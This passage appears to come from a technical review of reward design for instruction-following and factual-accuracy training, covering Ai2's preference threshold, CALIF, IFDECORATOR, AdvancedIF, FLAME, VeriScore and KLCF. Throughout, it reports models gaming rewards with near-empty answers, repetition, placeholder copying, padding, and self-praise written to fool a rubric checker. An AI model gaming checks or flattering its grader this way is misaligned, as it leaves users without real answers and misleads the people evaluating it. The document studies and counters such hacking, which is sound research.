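The repetitive answer gets the highest reward from the checks alone, but adding the threshold puts the short solution ahead, because the 1.5-point gap between the bonus and the penalty is more than the value of one test. The gap can't make up for two tests. If the short solution had also left out "shoulder", it would have passed only two tests and received 3 points, less than the repetitive answer's 3.5.

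The repetitive answer also keeps a positive advantage in this group, so training would still make it more likely, though less strongly than before. The third answer might be the most useful to a reader who cares mainly about the maths, but it gets the lowest reward no matter how high its preference score is. The rule reduces the priority IF-RLVR gives to constraints but doesn't remove it.

### How the scale and the threshold affect the rule

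The rule's effect depends on how many points each passed test is worth, because the sum includes a fixed bonus. With checks alone, the points per test wouldn't matter, since GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, as Ai2 notes in the documentation for its training code. If each test were worth 10 points, the repetitive answer would get 39.5 and the short solution 31, so the preference model would mainly affect the ranking of answers that pass the same number of tests.

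The opposite happens if V is the average of the test results instead of their sum. Yoon, Seo and colleagues, who later tested a version of this rule with a language-model judge, write the IF-RLVR reward as an average in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). With an average, the repetitive answer would get 0.5 and the short solution 1.75. An answer that passed one test of four and had a low preference score would get −0.25, less than if it had failed every test. Without the multipliers and weights, a reader can't tell which of these cases is closest to Pyatkin and colleagues' run.

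Unlike adding the preference score directly, the threshold gives an answer that scores 15 the same bonus as one that scores 8, so the model gains nothing from adding more bold type or flattery once it is past 7. The threshold also prevents an extremely high preference score from outweighing any number of failed checks, as it could in a plain sum. But it discards information, since raising an answer's score from 2 to 6 earns nothing, while raising it from 6.9 to 7.1 earns 1.5 points.

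A single threshold for all prompts is also hard to justify. Since only score differences matter in a preference model's training, a 7 on a maths problem may not mean the same as a 7 on a request for a poem. If all eight sampled answers to an easy prompt score above 7, every answer that passes a check gets the same bonus, and the preference model does not affect which of them the training reinforces.

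The same could happen at the low end. Some IFTrain constraints tell the model to repeat the user's request word for word without answering it. A preference model might well score a correct response below 7 because it contains no answer. If every response that passes the constraint check scores below the threshold, they all lose half a point and the preference term again can't separate them. Comparing each score with the average for its own prompt would avoid both problems, although it would give a bonus to the best of several bad answers.

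The threshold is most useful when all eight answers to a prompt pass every test, because the model would then learn nothing from the checks alone. If four of the answers score above 7, those four get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, so the model can keep learning to write better answers after it has learned to meet the constraints.

### How much chat quality came back

Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with the combined reward for 1,100 steps and compared it with the model trained on checks alone. The table also includes the final Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 had earlier trained from Tülu 3 8B DPO with a more general round of RLVR.

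| Model | IFEval | Ai2 IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B (Ai2's final model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

Training on checks alone lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points. Training on the combined reward recovered 10.3 of those points (about 84%), but it kept only 5.0 of the 11.1 points that checks alone had gained on IFEval, and 4.5 of the 19.1 (about a quarter) on Ai2 IFBench.

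Pyatkin and colleagues call this a good balance, which it may be for a general chatbot, but the gain on unfamiliar constraints is small. With 300 prompts, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain much of the 4.5-point improvement. Ai2's final model, which doesn't use the threshold rule, scores only 1.1 points lower on Ai2 IFBench and does better on AlpacaEval 2. The combined reward's clearest advantage over that model is 3.7 points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data.

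### Why the preference model may not deserve the credit

The run with the combined reward lasted 1,100 steps and sampled 8 answers per prompt, while the main runs on checks alone lasted about 2,000 steps and sampled 16. The shorter training could explain the lower Ai2 IFBench score and higher AlpacaEval 2 score in the table even if the preference term had no effect, because the model had less time to learn the constraints and to lose its chat ability.

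The Ai2 IFBench result can vary widely even without a preference model. In the comparison with DPO, the team also trained Tülu 3 8B DPO with GRPO on checks alone, using a smaller set of 31,751 prompts. That model scored 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on Ai2 IFBench, almost the same as the model trained on the combined reward. The drop from 44.6 to 30 may therefore be due more to the training data or settings than to the preference threshold. The paper gives no AlpacaEval 2 score for the model trained on checks alone, so it's unclear whether its chat answers got worse.

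AlpacaEval 2 is also a favorable test for a reward that includes a preference model, because the benchmark's judge and the preference model may both overrate certain styles. Some of the recovered points could therefore come from answers that look better without being more accurate or useful. Scores on maths and knowledge would help show whether this happened, but Pyatkin and colleagues report them only for the models trained on checks alone. They also don't report how often the model trained on the combined reward still wrote answers made of keywords.

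Pyatkin and colleagues tried only one threshold, one bonus and one penalty. A lower threshold might have excluded the keyword answers while keeping most sensible ones, and so preserved more of the gain on Ai2 IFBench. A larger penalty might have done the same. The team leaves other ways of combining the rewards to future work.

A fairer experiment would train one model on checks alone and another on the combined reward, using the same prompts, number of samples and number of steps, and test both every few hundred steps. If the combined reward works, its model should have better chat scores when both models meet the same share of constraints. If the chat scores are equal, a developer could get the same result with less compute by stopping checks-only training early.

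## Later evidence of reward hacking in constraint checks

Ai2's experiment left it unclear whether the preference score or the shorter training had protected the model's chat quality. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a comparison that kept the training settings the same. They also found that the problem extends well beyond Ai2's experiment and proposed a way to protect quality without a preference model.

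### Full marks for answers with little content

Yoon and colleagues gave leading models the prompts from Ai2 IFBench and measured the share of prompts on which each model met the constraints. They also had three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rate how well each answer served the underlying request on a scale from 1 to 10.

Given a request that called for an explanation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro explained the matter fully, and the three ratings averaged 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but its average rating was 2.00. An explanation could easily have met the constraint.

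The models that met more constraints tended to write worse answers. All the models that Yoon and colleagues tested both with and without a constraint did well without one, and adding a constraint lowered quality most for the models with the highest constraint scores. Artificial Analysis evaluates instruction following by the constraint score alone, so a model could rank high there and still write answers like DeepSeek's.

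Part of the drop may be unavoidable, as with the tiramisu recipe that can't use any word twice, but the DeepSeek example doesn't involve that kind of conflict.

To see whether RLVR contributes to the problem, Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from OLMo 3, Ai2's family of open models. Each pair had one version from after DPO and one from after the RLVR stage that followed. In all three pairs, the RLVR version met more constraints but wrote worse answers. OLMo 3's RLVR also included tasks other than constraints, so these pairs alone can't show that the constraint checks caused the decline.

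### What a constraint check omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the checks miss. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximize:

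log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which a checker can test, and the second measures how natural the answer is as a response to the request alone. A reward based only on constraint checks omits the second term, so training can lower it without reducing the reward. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores high on the first term and very low on the second, because hardly anyone would answer a request for an explanation that way.

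A language model can estimate the second term, because it assigns a probability to each token of an answer. Yoon and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer's tokens:

ℓ(y; x) = (1 / number of tokens) · Σ log π(token | x, earlier tokens).

Here π is the model before reinforcement learning, and it is given the request without the constraints. In the OLMo 3 pairs, this average was lower after RLVR, as expected from the argument.

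This average does not follow exactly from Bayes' rule, which uses the sum of the logarithms. That sum falls with every added token and so favors short answers. Averaging removes that bias, but a long run of easily predicted tokens then raises the score.

### Why rewarding likelihood led to repetition

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the missing term to the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They gave each answer that passed at least one check a bonus of 0.1 · exp(ℓ), where exp(ℓ) is the typical probability of a token in the answer.

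Training raised the likelihood from an average ℓ of −1.50 to −0.68, or from a probability of about 22% to 51% for the typical token. But rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from training on checks alone. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. Only 17.7% of two-token sequences were distinct, down from 71.3% before training.

Repetition raises the likelihood score because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times, so each new copy raises the average. The trained model had learned to exploit this score as well as the constraint checks.

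Raising the typical probability from 22% to 51% adds less than 0.03 to the reward bonus, but GRPO magnifies even differences this small when all the sampled answers to a prompt pass the same number of checks.

### CALIF's lower and upper bounds

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, instead rewards a likelihood within a range. Before training, the starting model writes two answers for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. It then computes ℓ for both answers using only the request. The constrained answer gives the lower bound ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one gives the upper bound ℓ₁.

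If v is the share of constraint checks that an answer passes, its reward is

- v if ℓ < ℓ₀,
- v + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0,
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁, or if v = 0.

In the main experiments, α is 0.1. An answer below the lower bound fits the request less well than the starting model's attempt, so it gets credit for the constraints it meets but no bonus. An answer above the upper bound is more predictable than an ordinary reply with no constraints to meet, which suggests repetition, so it gets no reward. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no answer can earn the bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

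One IFBench prompt is a request for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The table shows the rule applied to four possible answers, with invented likelihoods and bounds of −1.6 and −0.9. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages if these were the only answers in the group.

| Answer | ℓ | Checks alone | CALIF | Advantage, checks alone | Advantage, CALIF |
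|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the four names with the right marks | −5.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Defines all four with the right marks | −1.3 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Defines all four without the marks | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Repeats one definition many times with the right marks | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −1.00 |

CALIF rejects the repetitive answer, but the bare list of names still gets nearly as large an advantage as the real definitions. As with Ai2's threshold, the bonus matters most when every sampled answer passes the check. In that case, the size of the bonus makes no difference to GRPO, which may be why CALIF preserved Qwen3-1.7B's quality at every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

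Both bounds were necessary. Without the lower one, Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16, the same as with checks alone. Without the upper one, it fell to 3.51 and the answers grew longer. Since each bound comes from a single sampled answer, Yoon and colleagues also tried estimating them from eight samples. Slightly narrower and wider ranges gave about the same results as the original.

CALIF takes little compute to run. Many reinforcement learning systems, including this one, already keep a copy of the starting model to penalize large departures from it. CALIF uses that copy to compute ℓ, which takes at most one extra pass over each answer.

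The method assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, and it can't determine whether an answer is true. Suppose the South Pole answer has 30 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to the correct last digit of the year and 1% to the wrong one. Using the wrong digit lowers ℓ by only 0.15 (the logarithm of 90, divided by 30), so an answer with the wrong date could easily stay within the range and receive the bonus.

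### Results with matched training

Yoon and colleagues trained each of five models separately with CALIF and with checks alone. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had used. Both methods used the same GRPO settings and the same 95,373 prompts from Ai2, each with one to five constraints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers. The table gives the averages over the five models.

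| Training | Constraints met on Ai2 IFBench (%) | Rated quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and avoided the loss of quality. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol rated CALIF's answer better 1,065 times and the answer from checks-only training better 222 times, with 213 ties. It judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed.

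Training on checks alone lowered quality by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had learned to meet a new constraint, and by 1.26 points on prompts where the starting model had already passed. One prompt in the second group asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. The starting model gave a good explanation within the limit. After training on checks alone, the model's entire answer was "config". A one-word answer can't break the limit, so it earned the same reward as the explanation.

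The largest drops came on constraints about individual words. These constraints were the hardest for the starting models, and training on checks alone produced its biggest gains and shortest answers there. Ai2's team had also seen its largest improvement on word constraints, so some of that improvement may have come from answers with very little content.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether limiting how far Qwen3-1.7B moves during training could match CALIF's results. They did this by strengthening the penalty for departing from the starting model. A penalty strong enough to restore the original quality of 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the starting 22.22%. CALIF reached 28.78% with a quality of 4.01. This is close to the fair comparison that Ai2's experiment lacked, though it doesn't cover stopping checks-only training early.

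The improvement also appeared on three benchmarks that test a wider range of instructions, where language models judge whether answers meet written criteria. Across five models and nine measures, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checks alone beat it in 14. Training on checks alone beat CALIF four times, always on output format, the measure most like the training constraints.

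These results still depend heavily on language models as judges. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, and their rating prompt includes depth and detail, which could favor longer answers. That bias might exaggerate the gap between CALIF and checks-only training, but any reasonable reader would still prefer an explanation of the code to the answer "config".

### A judge's bonus against a likelihood bonus

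Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a quality score from a language-model judge. An answer that passed at least one check received the same bonus of 0.1 if the judge scored it above its average for the training data. This is the closest matched test of pairing constraint checks with a quality model. The bonus rule resembles Ai2's threshold rule, but the bonus is much smaller, low scores carry no penalty, and the judge is a prompted language model instead of a trained preference reward model.

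The starting model judged its own answers in one version, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged them in the other. The last column gives the score on ComplexBench's questions about whether an answer is useful and factually correct.

| Model trained | Source of the bonus | Constraints met on Ai2 IFBench (%) | Rated quality | ComplexBench utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 58.60 |
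| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 57.69 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 63.16 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Starting model as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 | 61.90 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Larger model as judge | 41.00 | 5.32 | 62.94 |

CALIF met more constraints in every comparison, while the judge's bonus led to higher quality ratings in three of four. The judges had an advantage on quality because they scored answers during training with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation. The utility scores suggest that some of their lead came from this shared prompt. For Tülu, the larger judge produced the highest quality rating but the lowest utility score, about 3 points below the starting model's 58.89.

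The differences in constraint satisfaction are small for a benchmark of 300 prompts. Yoon and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. CALIF's score with Tülu is almost the same as the 30 that Ai2 reported for its preference threshold on the same starting model. The comparison is rough because the training and evaluation differed, but it provides no evidence that likelihood protects constraint satisfaction better than a trained preference model does. To settle the question, a team would need to train the same model separately with each method under the same settings.

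CALIF has a clearer advantage in compute and memory. A judge has to generate a score for every sampled answer, and the larger judge requires keeping a second model with 30 billion parameters in memory.

### An intent check that can reject an answer

CALIF and Ai2's rule both let a useless answer keep some or all of its credit for passing the checks. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes every constraint check and also passes a language model's check that it does what the user wanted. Otherwise it gets 0. The answer made of keywords in Ai2's flower shop example would get 0 under this rule, as long as it failed the intent check.

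The team, led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this second test IntentCheck. It prompts a language model to check the answer for missing parts, gaps or contradictions in the reasoning, a poor fit to the type of request, and safety problems, and then to give a final yes or no. Separate scripts test hard constraints, and the language model tests soft constraints using a list of yes-or-no questions.

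A rule this strict can give every answer to a hard prompt a 0, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Guo and colleagues therefore filtered their prompts by difficulty before training. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each prompt eight times and kept only those it passed at least once but no more than half the time. After removing maths, coding and reasoning tasks, they had 3,625 training prompts.

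Prompts called trip wires measure reward hacking by inviting a known shortcut. For example, a prompt may ask for a title in double angle brackets and show the format as `<<title>>`. A simple program looks for answers that copy the placeholder instead of writing a title. Other shortcuts include empty list entries and meaningless repetition. The results never affect the reward, so the model can't learn from them to avoid detection.

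Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the share of trip-wire prompts with such shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. When scripts were the only reward, the share peaked at 65.74%. In one run without IntentCheck, the model had to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, in capital letters and with some text in italics. It wrote "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with several words in italics.

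Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without IntentCheck also raised its IFEval score to 90.0%, compared with 83.7% for the full system. A developer who looked only at IFEval would therefore have picked the version with more reward hacking. The full system still improved on the model's starting score of 72.6%, and the average over 12 tests of general ability stayed about the same, at 67.2 compared with 67.0.

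Unlike Yoon and colleagues' evidence, this evidence doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of quality, because a program detects the shortcuts. But it covers only shortcuts that the team anticipated, so a model could avoid every placeholder and still write an answer with little content.

### Constraints that code cannot test

For soft constraints, the checker has to be a language model, and the trained model can learn to produce answers that it wrongly accepts. He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *AdvancedIF*. Their benchmark, one of the three broader tests that Yoon and colleagues used, has 1,645 conversations written by human experts. Each comes with a rubric, a list of up to 20 criteria that the final answer should meet, such as using a certain tone or following a preference from earlier in the conversation.

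He and colleagues also trained a language model on rubrics. People can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so one version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rubrics. Another version judged whether an answer met each criterion. The team first trained this checker on about 5,000 prompts with experts' verdicts and explanations, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. The checker's reward was the share of criteria on which it agreed with the experts.

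The checker's F1 score rose from 0.515 for the untrained model to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. The improvement is large, but the checker still makes many mistakes that a model in training could exploit.

Early in the project, the trained model began adding claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the checker gave these answers undeserved rewards. The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of strange additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

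Responses to a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class show the effect. The model trained with the two criteria simply wrote five jokes. The model trained without them added a note after each joke on the requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set until the text broke off. He and colleagues say that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after.

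Training with the final system, which rewarded the model only if it met every criterion, raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. Rewarding the share of criteria met raised it only to 53.6%. Ai2 used this kind of partial credit, but it may have done worse here because AdvancedIF itself counts an answer as correct only if it meets all the criteria. He and colleagues also tested an equal mix of the two rewards. They report an average of 55.7%, but the three category scores in the same row average 52.8%, so it's unclear whether the mix did better than partial credit.

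The examples also show why a rubric checker shouldn't replace simple programs. In one, the model had to write a birthday invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation marks. With the untrained checker, the model kept recounting its exclamation marks and rewriting the invitation. With the trained checker, it wrote a single, sensible invitation but used ten exclamation marks, which a simple counter would have caught.

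## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

Like constraint checks, rewards for factual accuracy can favor answers that contain very little. The usual measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker finds to be correct. A model can raise its precision by leaving out guesses, as intended, but also by writing one safe sentence, declining to answer, or reciting true facts about something else.

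Suppose a user asks for an account of Amundsen's expedition to the South Pole. A brief answer makes 2 claims, both correct. A full account makes 30 claims, 27 of them correct. An off-topic answer names Amundsen and then describes the climate and wildlife of Antarctica, with 29 of its 30 claims correct. Precision, the share of claims that are correct, is 100% for the brief answer, 90% for the full account and 97% for the off-topic answer. Ranking by precision therefore puts the full account last, although it is the only answer that gives the user what they asked for. A refusal makes no claims, so its precision is undefined and the developer has to choose its reward.

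### FLAME keeps the two rewards apart

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual reward in preference training favors long, detailed answers, which leads the model to make more false claims. They argued that a single score represents accuracy poorly, so they used one score for how well an answer followed the instruction and another for the share of its claims that were correct, using retrieved text as evidence.

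FLAME ranks separate sets of DPO pairs by the instruction reward and the factual reward instead of adding the two rewards together. A language model first sorts the instructions into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. All of the instructions supply pairs ranked by the instruction reward, and those that need facts also supply pairs ranked by the factual reward. FLAME discards a factual pair if its two answers differ by more than 0.5 in the instruction reward, which keeps the model from learning large differences in helpfulness from these pairs.

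A pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model showed that the source of the preference pairs matters too. Answers the model wrote using retrieved documents had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for its unaided answers. But when the model was trained with DPO to prefer the aided answers to the unaided ones, it scored only 23.5. When the pairs contained only unaided answers, ranked by FActScore, it scored 41.6. Lin and colleagues suggest that the aided answers contained facts the model didn't know, so learning to imitate them encouraged it to make things up.

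The finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than one with standard training, and it won 51.2% of comparisons with that model on general instructions. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME and reproduced the result on biographies but not the one on general instructions. Their version scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9, but won only 37.7% of the comparisons. They had to replace reward models that Lin's team never released and a judge that is no longer available, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness now looks doubtful.

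### Precision, detail and relevance in one formula

Reinforcement learning needs a faster checker than DPO does, because it has to score new answers throughout training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) built a factual reward fast enough for this. The team, mostly at Meta, released a first version in August 2025. They wanted to improve models that reason in writing before they answer, because these models made more false claims than comparable models that don't. For example, DeepSeek-R1's precision was about 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's.

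Their checker, VeriScore, uses language models to extract the verifiable claims from an answer and compare each one with Google search results. It scores each answer separately, whereas RewardAgent's check compares answers in pairs. The original program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending requests in batches. Checking used 32 H100 GPUs, and training used another 40.

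If an answer makes T claims and the search results support F of them, the reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The fraction measures precision, the logarithm measures detail, and W measures relevance. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

The judge supplies the preference part of this combined reward. It is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model the team trained, as it was before that training. It writes its own answer to the question and judges whether that or the new answer is better. The judge only has to detect when an answer has become less helpful than the original model's, so it doesn't matter here that a small model can't judge facts reliably.

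The table applies the formula to the three answers about Amundsen, with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the values Chen and colleagues used for their main model. It assumes that the judge prefers only the full account to its own answer.

| Answer | Claims (T) | Correct (F) | Precision | F / (T + 1) | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Full account | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
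| Off-topic | 30 | 29 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the reward for short answers, which moves the brief answer from first place to last. The relevance bonus then puts the full account ahead of the off-topic answer. But the bonus is small, and if the full account had only 24 correct claims, it would get 0.87 and fall behind the off-topic answer again. The team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.1 stays small beside a large difference in precision.

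The fraction also determines how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. If the new claim has a probability q of being correct, it raises the expected fraction only when

q > F / (T + 1).

For the full account, the model should be more than 87% sure. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the detail term would lower this threshold to about 78%, so the model would gain from including claims it is less sure of.

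### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000, using four answers per question. They tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard. The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

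| Training | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | – | – | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
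| GRPO, all three terms | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| GRPO, all three with more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. This is good evidence for pairing a fact checker with even a crude preference signal. The precision and detail terms without the judge produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

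The relevance term also explains much of the main model's 16.6-point advantage in win rate over DPO. DPO training used preference pairs based on precision, with the two answers kept similar in length, and reached a win rate of 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone reached 43.5%, so about two-thirds of the gap closed only when the judge was added to the reward.

The main model doesn't use the detail term. Its answers still contained 23% more correct claims than the original model's, and its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. With λ = 0.1, unsupported claims rose to 17.0 per answer, as expected from the lower threshold for doubtful claims.

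Precision improved on all six test sets. The gain was largest on Factory-Hard, from 22.2% to 54.8%, but this was the only set on which the main model's win rate fell below half, at 47.1%. The experiments include no version trained only on the judge's verdicts, so they can't show how accurate the model would have become with a preference signal alone. The team used the same checking method for the reward and the test scores, but ran it with different language models. They had no human ratings, which they considered too expensive at an estimated $4 per answer.

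Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with a tenth of the training, updating only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Such a short run is weak evidence about the full method, but their analysis of the reward is more useful. The reward included a relevance term, yet it still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because the precision term had much more influence. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, which was at the low end of the range for the methods in the study that wrote long answers; the highest was 46%. So the reward favors padding, but there was no sign in this run that training on it led to more padding.

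### KLCF searches before training starts

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method from the Chinese company Baidu that relies on the model's existing knowledge, without any searching during training.

For each training question, the original model writes eight answers. Another model extracts the claims, and a verifier compares each one with ten Wikipedia documents and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which later scores claims from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

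During reinforcement learning, a model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradicted or missing. With the weights that worked best, the reward is

reward = ¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truthfulness + 0.1 · preference + length and format terms.

Recall is the share of all checklist items that the answer gets right. Precision is the share of the items it addresses that it gets right. If an answer gets 6 of 10 items right, contradicts 2 and leaves out 2, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. Truthfulness is the average score of all the answer's claims, including those that aren't on the checklist. The preference score comes from a trained preference reward model, whereas Chen's formula uses the judge's verdict.

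The next table shows how Qwen2.5-14B's results changed when Li and colleagues changed the factual weights. LongWiki and LongFact are tests of long factual answers. LongWiki's recall measures the number of correct claims against a target of 32. The win rate is against the original model.

| Factual part of the reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
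|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Both, with the weights above | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

Training with the truthfulness score alone led the model to say less, just as a plain precision reward would. Using only the checklist preserved detail but hardly improved accuracy. Combining the two improved both detail and accuracy, though precision stayed well below the level reached with the truthfulness score alone.

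The 94.6% win rate was against a weak opponent, a base model with ten example answers in its prompt and no chat training. When the team started from a fine-tuned model instead, KLCF beat that model in 79.3% of comparisons on LongFact, and a simpler reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims beat it in 70.3%. The two rewards had nearly equal F1 scores on LongFact, 0.692 for KLCF and 0.685 for the simpler one. The simpler reward scored slightly higher on Factory, another of the tests.

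KLCF's clearest advantage is its efficiency. With requests running in parallel, its factual reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore. It needed no searches, while VeriScore needed about 33, and a language model had to read about 1,450 tokens rather than 334,000. Computing the rewards for one training step took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but at these speeds KLCF would make up that time within about 78 steps, and developers can reuse the checklists and the model.

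The drawback is a weaker check. The truthfulness model scores a claim based on the claim's wording and the model's own training, much as a preference model does, so a plausible falsehood can get a high score. The checklist contains only facts that appeared in the original model's answers and were confirmed by Wikipedia. KLCF can therefore train a model to express its existing knowledge more fully and carefully, but it isn't designed to teach new facts.

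The preference score's contribution is also unclear. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already had chat training, they removed that score and relied on a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The FActScore still rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and the trained model won 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact.

### Key points written for each question

A count of correct claims rewards any true fact, and a checklist drawn from the model's own answers can omit what the user most needs. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies what a good answer to each question should contain. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each write a list of key points, and a third model merges them into a single list of at most 25 points. Some points are required and others optional. For the Amundsen question, the date of arrival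 might be required and the number of sled dogs optional.

Coverage measures how much of the list an answer includes. Until the answer has every required point, coverage is

0.8 · (required points covered / all required points).

After that, it is 0.8 plus 0.2 times the share of optional points covered. An answer with four of five required points gets 0.64, even if it also covers every optional one. The full reward is

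reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · W.

G is 1 if the checker finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. W is again a judge's preference for the new answer over the original model's. The judge is told to ignore factuality and not to decide on length alone.

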